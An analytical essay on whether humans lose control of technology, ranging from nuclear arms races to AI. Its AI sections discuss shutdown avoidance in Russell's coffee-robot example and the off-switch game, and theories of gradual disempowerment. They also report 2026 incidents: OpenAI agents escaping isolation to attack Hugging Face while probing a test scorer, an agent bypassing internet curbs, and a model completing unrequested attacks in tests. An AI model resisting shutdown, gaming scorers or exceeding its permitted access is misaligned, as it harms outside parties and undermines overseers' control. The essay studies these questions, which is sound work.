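In an arms race of this kind, each government controls its own arsenal, but the governments lack collective control, the ability to bring about together the restraint that both would prefer to the race. To say they "lost" this control is slightly misleading, since two hostile governments may never have had it. But the United States did lose the ability to prevent a nuclear arms race, even temporarily, by its own restraint alone. After the Soviet test in 1949, it needed Soviet restraint as well.

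This powerlessness is real as well as felt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a government that had overcome its fear and loved life, as Fromm hoped, would still get 0 if it restrained itself alone. It needs an agreement that makes cheating unprofitable and a way to detect cheating quickly. In the Stag Hunt, a change of belief could be enough if both sides changed their minds and each knew that the other had.

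If the pressure comes mainly from home, a treaty with the rival would leave much of its cause in place. Citizens would have lost control to their own generals, contractors and intelligence officers, and could regain some of it by cutting budgets or by having someone with no stake in the result count the rival's missiles.

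## The view that intelligent machines could escape control

A missile has no aims, so anyone who claims that missiles control their makers has to explain this by people's beliefs, their organisations' needs or their fear of rivals. AI adds another possibility, because engineers now build systems that choose their own steps towards a goal. Such a system compares the available actions and takes the one whose expected results score best by some measure, which requires no feelings. It can do things nobody told it to do, and some of them may make it harder to stop.

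### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in Science, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. His evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). To choose a move, such a program added up weighted factors, including the pieces gained and their freedom to move. It then reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen.

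Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for people to understand them in time, even though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He thought people could probably understand any machine they built sooner or later, but perhaps only after it had finished its task. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. In the same way, a machine's owner may have a working off switch and not know that he should use it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

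The factory, like Goethe's broom, does exactly what its owner ordered. Wiener also retold *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. He concluded that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He applied this to nuclear war. Because nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, its programmers would use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

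Norbert Wiener was less convincing when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that masters want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman owner. But the slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and a program doesn't acquire wishes by getting better at checkers. Wiener's example of an automated factory that makes more bottles than its owner can sell doesn't require the machine to have wishes.

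Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

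Samuel was right that the program had no will, but he conceded much of his argument by allowing for subsidiary intentions. An intermediate goal can follow from the programmer's instructions by sound rules and still be one he would have forbidden had he thought of it. Samuel's reply explains where a machine's goals come from, but it doesn't answer Wiener's question of whether people would notice in time that the goals were wrong.

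Two decades later, Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. He wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. He also pointed out that Wiener had been quite calm in 1952, when he believed computers would always be far too simple to rival a brain. Samuel's judgment of those fears was fair for the first thirty years of computing, but most computers in that period followed instructions that somebody had written out, and Wiener's warning was about machines that learned.

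Wiener blamed people's attitudes as well as the speed of machines. When U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness" and complained of a worship of gadgetry, which is close to what Fromm called idolatry. Laziness is a separate problem from the one of speed raised in Science, since even the most alert engineer may be too slow.

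### What learning changes

Samuel chose the factors that his program considered, so he could see from the weights roughly why it preferred one move to another. Engineers who build a modern neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, instead write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network's output scores well. What the network has learned is spread across those numbers, and even its builders can interpret them only in part.

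Everything in the network still comes from people, who chose the data, the procedure and the scoring. In that sense Samuel's claim holds. But he supposed that engineers specify their intentions in advance, whereas here they have specified a score that stands in for what they want. Suppose they reward a system whenever the software it writes passes their tests. It may learn to write correct software, or it may learn to write software that passes tests. As long as the tests catch every mistake, nobody can tell which it has learned. The difference appears only when the system meets a test that incorrect software can pass. Wiener's problem therefore arises twice, once when people choose the score and again when the system learns from it.

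Surprising behavior does not make a system hard to stop. A programmer can still unplug a checkers program that regularly surprises him. An argument that people could lose control of a machine must also explain why it would act against someone trying to shut it down.

### Fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the best-known reason. He co-wrote *TASRA* (2023), which classifies the harms AI could do to society and traces the worry from Butler through Turing and Wiener to present research. Russell thinks the field has defined its task wrongly. Engineers give a machine an objective, which it treats as complete and correct, but nobody can write down everything people care about. If the objective leaves something out, the machine will give up any amount of it for a small gain in what the objective includes, as Wiener's factory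 did with its owner's money. A more capable machine makes this worse because it finds more things to trade away.

A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to avoid being stopped. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is "dead". Even without a survival instinct, the robot can work out that it will not deliver the coffee once it is switched off, and the same reasoning applies to almost any task. Critics reply that a machine will not resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, seems to have assumed in 1951 that people might at least keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments".

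*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, turned this disagreement into a mathematical problem. In the game, a machine with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The machine aims to do what is best for that person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose it thinks the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

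0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, an informed person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is the best option, and the machine has a reason to keep the off switch working, because disabling it would lose the benefit of what the person knows. A machine that is certain its action is worth +10 gets 10 whether it waits or not, so it gains nothing by deferring to the person.

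People also make mistakes. If the person has the same chance e of deciding wrongly on good plans and bad ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e, or 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off as long as e is below about 43 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for more confident machines.

| Machine's probability that the plan is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who is never wrong | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
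|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is 99 per cent sure of its plan should therefore wait only for someone who is wrong less than one time in fifty. It would gain at most 0.2 by waiting, so it should also act without waiting if it would lose more than that through the delay. Wiener's point about speed applies here, because a faster machine loses more while it waits for a human to read the plan.

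Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. If the machine is certain of the outcome, waiting is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational. They did not think that every machine should always defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

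### Doubts about the off-switch game

The example works because the person knows the value of the action and the machine does not, an assumption that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit. The assumption is reasonable when the plan is to order dinner, but a person may understand a plan to rearrange a national power grid less well than the machine does, and their error rate would probably be higher than 18 per cent.

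A more serious difficulty is that the machine in the game already aims at the person's good and is unsure only what that good is. Engineers who train a network to get a high score may end up with one that pursues the score. For such a system, an attempt to switch it off is a sign that its score is about to stop rising, which gives it no reason to shut down. The theorem describes how one kind of machine would behave but not how to build it, and today's training methods don't guarantee that they will produce it.

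Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged other limits. In their game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it could learn this another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide. A designer also can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything, because a machine that keeps asking is not much use. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the machine could choose from. A company selling AI systems would therefore be under some pressure to make them more confident than they should be.

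Still, the game settles part of the original dispute. Even without a built-in survival instinct, a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown, and it can also have a reason to accept shutdown without being forced. The outcome depends on what the machine is trying to do and how sure it is, and its builders have some influence over both.

### Losing control without a revolt

People might also lose control even if every machine did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the economy, the state and culture. In their account, all three serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because none of them could run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than votes and purchases, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

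In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over the remaining work too. Wages would then no longer be the main way money reaches households, and firms would have less and less reason to make what households want.

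Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced to. If a government mistreats people badly enough, its army may refuse to fire on them. If most revenue came from taxing the profits of AI, and machines did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens with much less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and, in their account, are less answerable to their people because they don't need to tax them.

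The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology no longer needs healthy human followers to survive.

Using one of these institutions to correct another can move the problem, for example from the market to the government. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax the companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them, and the government would gain more power over the people it supports.

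People who lost control of intelligent machines might still be richer than ever, but they could no longer steer the economy or the law. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe much the same process as an "erosion of control". Hendrycks directs a centre for AI safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. They expect managers who refuse to rely on AI to lose out to those who do. Once machines set the pace of business, people need more machines to keep up, and they gradually lose the skills to take over again. Switching the machines off becomes like switching off the power grid. An army that gave up its automated defences would be at the mercy of one that kept them. People hand over power in "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions",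 without anyone seizing it.

Butler's machines also took over gradually, but they still needed people and so looked after them. The newer writers worry about what happens when machines no longer need people.

The process is hard to regulate because nobody in particular would be to blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and the work of many agents. According to that analysis, much of the response has to come later, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. *TASRA* likewise has a separate category for harms for which no single institution is primarily responsible.

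The evidence from rentier states supports a narrower conclusion, that governments listen less to people whose money they do not need. The rulers of an oil state keep their power, and AI might likewise only move power to the people at the top, as in the objection to Mumford. Kulveit and colleagues think that owners and officials would lose control too, because the systems would be too fast and complex to oversee and rivals who delegated more would beat those who delegated less. This part of the argument relies on competition, as Dafoe's theory does. Where competition is weak, the owners could keep control of the machines and stop listening to the rest of the population.

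People who do no paid work can still have political power. Pensioners don't earn wages or serve in the army, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections count only as long as officials and soldiers enforce the result, and AI might take those jobs. No country has ever run without its people's work, so nobody has been able to check whether this is right.

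*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which intelligent machines escape control for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If progress stalled for a decade, people would have time to decide which jobs they wanted to keep for themselves, so slow progress helps the machines' opponents as much as the machines.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and thinking of it as a separate species leads to bad predictions and bad policy. They present this view as a description of AI today, a forecast and a recommendation.

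Much of their case is about speed. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, since a model can do well in an evaluation without being useful to anyone. Electricity took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads at a similar pace, societies will have time to see what goes wrong and fix it.

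They also object to the word "intelligence" because they think it conflates capability (what a system can do) with power (how much it can change the world). A capable system has little power until somebody gives it a bank account, a machine to run or permission to act. Organisations can withhold these things, monitor how the system uses them and build in ways to shut it down, as they already do with other dangerous equipment. On this view, people don't have to outwit a system more intelligent than they are in order to control it.

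This bears on Russell's argument. A system that took its orders as literally as Wiener's factory would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with a large one, and its owners would have good commercial reasons to fix or discard it. It also bears on gradual disempowerment, since Narayanan and Kapoor deny that human labour will become superfluous. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more of people's jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it. They want policy to aim for resilience, meaning that societies should prepare to limit and repair damage whatever its source.

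In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of sudden leaps in capability. They also reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI decides its own future. In a note to readers, they admit that they are stating a worldview more than defending a proposition and have not answered every counterargument. They held to their position in a later guide, summarised in 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They found it strange that readers should change their minds about the future of AI after a single release, OpenAI's GPT-5, and said that their thesis covers AI technologies in general, not just language models. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

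People who hold this view are right that one product cannot refute a forecast about decades, but they should then explain what could. An obvious test would be whether organisations give AI systems important work faster than they learn to supervise it.

The comparison with electricity is also less reassuring than it looks, because a normal technology can still leave its users with very little choice. Both Winner and Hendrycks et al. use electric power as an example of something people cannot realistically give up. The main disagreement is over whether people whose jobs are to control AI would actually control it. An employee who checks three of a system's decisions a day and can reverse any of them is in control of it, but one with the same job title who approves three thousand may have no control at all. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is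 popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and was supposed to keep them isolated from the outside world and from each other. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

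Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two interpretations of the incident that quickly formed. Some people saw the beginnings of a machine civilisation, with institutions and sacrifices for the common good, while security specialists saw badly isolated software, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026)
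 calls it a "normal accident", a term from the study of industrial disasters for accidents that complicated and tightly connected systems will sooner or later produce, even when no single part fails badly.

The sceptics are surely right that better isolation would have prevented the attack, and this supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since OpenAI's mistakes gave the agents their power. But weak isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried to. They were looking for a way to finish their task, and one wrote to the others, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" An ordinary program would have stayed in the same poorly isolated environment because it would not have been looking for a way to finish its task.

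METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. The finding does not suggest that the agents were trying to survive or to escape human control. OpenAI was using a score to measure a skill, and nobody there wanted an attack on another company. The case is a very good illustration of Wiener's warning, although Samuel could fairly reply that the agents' goals still came from the people who had trained and tested them.

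According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could shut the agents down but did not know that it had needed to. METR's team later spent a week at OpenAI going through the record, which Ingram notes was so long that they needed other AI agents to help them read it. People regained control, but they could not have worked out what had happened without relying on the same kind of system.

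### Later tests and a later escape

In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published test results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute gave the model tasks in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

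These figures show that a more capable model does not necessarily follow its instructions more closely. They do not measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, with the safeguards on. They also do not separate a greater tendency to exceed instructions from greater skill, since a weaker model may try the same thing and fail. An owner needs to know a model's tendencies to decide whether to trust it, though completed attacks matter more to a potential victim.

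OpenAI had another escape later that month. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that on 20 September an agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI was able to stop the training run, and the report mentions no attempt to prevent this. But the company had good reason to be careful after the Hugging Face incident two months earlier, and it still failed to keep an agent within its restrictions.

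### How much work Claude does

Evidence for the slower route would show people handing over work, usually without incident. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, another leading AI company, and concern its own model, Claude. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

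Anthropic produced all these numbers itself and used its own models to rate who was leading the work. It has something to gain from showing that Claude is useful, though it may have less to gain from showing how much it depends on Claude. The figures are also poor evidence about the rest of the economy, because a company full of AI specialists will adopt AI sooner than a hospital or a tax office.

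The figures are better evidence of how fast delegation can happen. The rise from a few per cent of the code to 80 per cent in little more than a year was far faster than the spread of electricity in factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to treat software companies as an exception. But doing a large share of the work is not the same as controlling it. An architect who draws none of the plans may still decide what gets built, and Anthropic's staff still supervise the work that Claude leads.

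Judging whether the staff are in control would require knowing how often they reject Claude's output, whether they catch the mistakes that matter, and how long the company could operate without Claude. Winner's proposal to give up a device temporarily and record what people miss would be a good way to test the last of these. Anthropic could try it for a month, if it thought it could risk losing ground to its competitors.

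## The view that people stay in control, and rule others through technology

Writers who reject the idea of runaway technology point to how unequally control over it is shared. They argue that some people have used technology to gain control over others, rather than people collectively losing control to it, and that anyone who says the machine is in charge helps to hide those people. A small number of officials and engineers planned nuclear missiles, while everyone else lived within the missiles' range. Similarly, people outside Anthropic have little say in how Claude develops, whoever controls it.

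Fromm himself quoted a remark that sums up this view well, Marx's claim in *The Holy Family* that history does nothing and living people do everything. The remark rules out history or technology as a hidden ruler, but anyone who says that particular people are in control still has to identify them.

### Lewis on power over nature

In *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures he gave in February 1943, the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis looked for the people who rule others through technology. He asked what people mean by "man's conquest of nature", using the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive as examples.

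Lewis argued that a man who pays to fly is no stronger than before, because the people who make, own or license aeroplanes can refuse to carry him. He may also be a target of bombs dropped from aeroplanes and propaganda broadcast by wireless. With contraceptives, people now alive decide whether later generations will exist and, if they breed selectively, what they will be like. Lewis concluded that man's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

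He thought better morals would not solve this problem. Public ownership of factories and laboratories would change the situation, but it would still give majorities power over minorities and, in practice, the government power over the people. He also argued that if one generation ever learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because that generation would have already decided how its descendants used them.

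The argument works best for technologies that a few people can keep to themselves. When many firms make the same cheap drug, none of them has much power over the sick. The contraceptive is also an odd example, since it is hard to see how people who never exist can be subject to anyone. But the hydrogen bomb fits Lewis's account very well, because few governments can make one, no private person can buy one, and it is useful mainly for threatening or killing other people.

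Lewis then imagined planners, the "Conditioners", who could design other people's characters through eugenics and a perfect applied psychology. Earlier teachers had handed down moral rules that they also had to obey. The Conditioners would decide what sort of conscience everyone else should have, so conscience could not guide their decision. They could act only on their impulses, which come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature would then rule the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else.

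If Lewis is right, the few would rule the many without being in control of themselves. But this assumes that someone who explains a value as a product of nature no longer has a reason to obey it. A mother who learns why evolution made her love her children does not usually love them less, and a Conditioner might keep his sense of fairness after learning where it came from. Lewis's account of who holds power doesn't depend on his later argument that the rulers lose control of themselves.

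### Monarchs and elites

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, applied a similar argument to nuclear weapons in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that the weapons have changed the American form of government, because a president can kill many millions of people without asking anyone. She quotes Richard Nixon's remark that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead within twenty-five minutes.

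In Scarry's account, the US Constitution required a government to get consent for a war twice. Congress had to declare it, and then a large part of the population had to be willing to fight. She reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power across the population. People who think a war is wrong can desert, mutiny or refuse to enlist, and if enough of them do, the war has to stop. A nuclear attack needs only a few crews, and it would be over before anyone else could refuse.

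Scarry's history is open to question. Congress has not declared war since 1942, but presidents fought in Korea and Vietnam with conventional weapons and large numbers of conscripts, so they evidently didn't need nuclear weapons to get around Congress. She can reply that a legislature with no say over nuclear war will soon stop insisting on its say over smaller wars, though this effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary deference to presidents. Her argument about soldiers is stronger because it does not depend on why Congress gave way.

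C. Wright Mills, a sociologist at Columbia University, had described a wider group of rulers in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that a small circle at the top of the corporations, the government and the armed forces made the most important American decisions. Its members came from similar backgrounds and often moved between these institutions. Congress dealt with lesser matters, and most citizens were spectators.

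Mills did not think elites planned everything. He used the word "fate" for results that nobody intends, which come from countless small decisions by people with little power. He thought fate could determine what happened in a society where power was widely scattered, but that where a few institutions controlled the economy and the weapons, the people at the top could change the outcome. They were therefore responsible even when they let events drift.

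In *The Causes of World War Three* (1958), Mills accused American and Soviet leaders of drifting towards war while regarding themselves as realists. He thought they could control events but were failing to do so, whereas Fromm had compared such leaders to a man on a runaway horse.

The political scientist Robert Dahl objected in 1958 that Mills had not shown that an elite ruled. Mills would have needed to show that the elite won most of a series of decisions on which it and other people disagreed. Counting inaction as a use of power also makes the theory hard to refute. The elite sometimes loses, as when Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner.

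Mills's argument is stronger for nuclear weapons. Very few people took part in the decision to bomb Hiroshima, and the public learned that the bomb existed only afterwards. But even a group this small could not end the arms race without Soviet restraint.

### Bicycles and machine tools

Scarry and Mills were mainly concerned with who controls a technology once it exists. Other scholars have studied how technologies come to take the form they do. In their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) separate two claims that determinists tend to combine. They partly accept that technology changes how people live together, but they reject the claim that technology itself changes independently of society, because that claim encourages people to ask only how to adapt to technology.

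The best-known case study is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1984 paper on the penny-farthing, a bicycle that had a huge front wheel and was easy to fall off. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older men disliked it because of the danger. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups were in effect looking at two different machines, one that worked and one that did not.

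Air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists made fun of them until bicycles with air tyres began to win races. A low bicycle with air tyres then suited both people who wanted safety and those who wanted speed. Pinch and Bijker date the process from 1879 to 1898. *The Social Construction of Technology* uses the term "interpretive flexibility" for the idea behind such studies, that design is an open process which can end differently in different social circumstances.

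The bicycle case counts against Ellul, as does the choice between a motorway and a railway, because nobody could measure which bicycle was best while its users disagreed about what it was for. But Bijker later went too far in writing that machines "work" because the relevant social groups have accepted them. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that this underplays the material world. Air tyres, for example, won over the racers because they were faster.

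The historian David Noble studied a technology that managers hoped to use to control their workers. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he described how, after the Second World War, American engineers automated the machine tools that cut metal parts. They could choose between two methods. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, which it then repeated. In numerical control, programmers in an office specified the movements as numbers.

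Numerical control won, and Noble argued that managers preferred it because they expected it to take control of the work away from the machinists, who used their skill to set their own pace. The US Air Force, which cared more about performance than cost, also paid for much of the development.

The Air Force also had a technical reason for its choice. New aircraft needed some curved parts that were extremely difficult to cut by hand, so a machinist would have struggled to give a good performance to record. This reason does less to explain why ordinary workshops, which made simpler parts, had so few alternatives. Noble also found that the managers did not get everything they wanted, because the machines still needed skilled operators to prevent expensive mistakes.

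Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes a cruder case. In the 1880s, the owner of a Chicago factory that made reaping machines bought iron-casting equipment that unskilled men could operate. It produced worse castings at a higher cost, and he gave it up after about three years. By then it had broken the moulders' union, which was why he had bought it. The purchase was a mistake by any ordinary measure of efficiency, so only the owner's conflict with his workers explains it.

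### Missile accuracy

MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is the study that bears most directly on nuclear weapons. Early American ballistic missiles typically missed by a mile or more, while the best ones of the 1980s missed by about a hundred metres.

Accuracy matters most against small, hardened targets such as missile silos. A common measure of a warhead's ability to destroy them is

Y^(2/3)/C²,

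where Y is its explosive force and C is the distance from the target within which half of such warheads would land. Halving C multiplies the result by 4. To get the same improvement from a bigger explosion, Y would have to be eight times as large, since 8^(2/3) = 4.

These missiles used inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and other onboard instruments measured the missile's movements and a computer worked out its position from them. MacKenzie argues that the steady improvement was neither natural nor inevitable, although it looks like a good example of technology following its own course.

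He traced the improvement to particular institutions. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet military targets, so it asked for precision. The Navy planned to use Polaris, its first submarine missile, to retaliate against cities, which are much easier to hit, and it cared more about having the missile ready on time. Charles Stark Draper, whose laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed guidance systems, believed in ever better gyroscopes and worked hard to find customers for them. Airlines also used inertial navigation, but they wanted it cheap and reliable. Once it could get an airliner across an ocean, they had little reason to pay for more accuracy.

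MacKenzie and Wajcman add that American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 rocket but produced significantly different missiles. This counts against the idea that one design leads naturally to the next. But the US Navy later bought Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to threaten missile silos, and Soviet missiles also became more accurate. Rivalry explains this convergence better than autonomous technology does, because the armed forces had enemies with silos and the airlines did not.

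Even the accuracy figures for American missiles were disputed. Test missiles flew from California to the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have crossed the Arctic, and critics doubted that the results would carry over. MacKenzie found that engineers close to the instruments were often less certain of the figures than the officials who relied on them. According to MacKenzie and Wajcman, politics often affected weapons indirectly, because engineers tried to keep politicians from scrutinizing their work. This partly supports Mills, though these engineers ranked well below the top of the elite he described.

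MacKenzie's study makes the arms race look like an ordinary product of budgets, careers and quarrels between services rather than an unstoppable force. *Wasting Assets*, in the London Review of Books, suggests that nuclear weapons are "an ordinary technology" and can become obsolete like any other. Even if the arms race and its weapons are ordinary, they can still be very hard to change.

People can also shape a technology without any of them controlling it. MacKenzie and Wajcman say that in almost all the cases they know of, no single force was dominant. Their example is the personal computer. Radicals who wanted to free computing from the army and big business helped create it, as did hobbyists who just wanted a machine to play with. IBM, which dominated the market for large computers, came to it late and lost much of its power as a result. Microsoft and Intel then became nearly as dominant,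 which the radicals had not intended.

### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the sociologists and the believers in autonomous technology. He used the term "technological momentum" to describe how a technical system becomes harder to change as money, skills and institutions gather around it. In his view, society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and the system increasingly shapes society as it gets older.

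Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry, which MacKenzie and Wajcman summarise. The firms that became IG Farben had learned to combine substances with hydrogen at high temperatures and pressures. They used the method first to make ammonia, then wood alcohol and finally petrol from coal. Each step seemed natural for a company that already had the plant and the experts. But the American company Du Pont made ammonia and wood alcohol by similar methods and did not go on to make petrol.

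The difference was mainly political. The German state wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off in a war, and making it drew IG Farben closer to the Nazi government. Twenty-three of its executives later stood trial at Nuremberg. Momentum gave the company's leaders a reason to look for a new use for their skills, but did not force them to become partners of the Nazis.

Hughes's later work on electricity is also evidence against Ellul's view that technical advantage would lead engineers to connect separate networks. In Chicago, a single company built a large unified system. In London, where local authorities guarded their independence, dozens of small suppliers with different voltages and frequencies survived for decades. British politicians eventually created a national grid, so the technical advantages did matter, but the timing depended on politics.

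Early choices can also last because people keep improving what they have already adopted. The standard keyboard layout helped stop the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming. Computers don't have that problem, but nearly everyone has learned the layout. MacKenzie and Wajcman consider the layout practically irreversible, although they think the evidence that other layouts are better is ambiguous.

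The word "momentum" comes from physics and is slightly misleading. A moving train keeps going by itself for a while, but an electricity network stops if its workers go home. Nuclear weapons need people too. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of the knowledge needed to design them exists only in their designers' heads. Momentum therefore depends on how many people have reasons to keep a system running and how much everyone else would lose if it stopped.

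Hughes's theory implies that technology is easiest to control at the beginning, when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, a change may mean closing factories and rebuilding cities. People who say that humans always remain in charge should therefore specify which stage of a technology's development they mean. The founders of an industry may have had many options, while their successors can only continue or make a very expensive change.

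### Winner's reply to the sociologists

Winner agreed that social forces shape technology, but he criticized the new studies in 1991, and *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* starts from that critique. He complained that the sociologists explained in great detail how a device came to exist and then lost interest in its effects on people. A history of the car that ended when manufacturers settled on a design would leave out the suburbs, the accidents and the smog.

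This criticism of how the bicycle study treats its subject is fair, and it matters even more for missiles. Whatever mundane reasons the services had for improving accuracy, the improvements made each side's silos more vulnerable to a first strike. A government that might lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. That pressure was just as real as it would have been if the missiles had been inevitable.

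Winner also asked about the people these studies overlook. Pinch and Bijker looked for the "relevant social groups", the people whose understanding of a device influenced its design. But some people have no influence because others have shut them out. The United States moved many inhabitants of Kwajalein atoll, in the Marshall Islands, off their home islands to make room for missile tests. These islanders had no say in how accurate missiles should be, yet the quest for accuracy changed their lives more than those of most generals.

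MacKenzie and Wajcman largely concede the point. Historians often identify the relevant groups from documents about a device, and those documents may not mention women, ethnic minorities or manual workers. MacKenzie and Wajcman admit they have no formula for dealing with this. Winner also worried that scholars who describe every group's view with equal interest may never say whose view was right.

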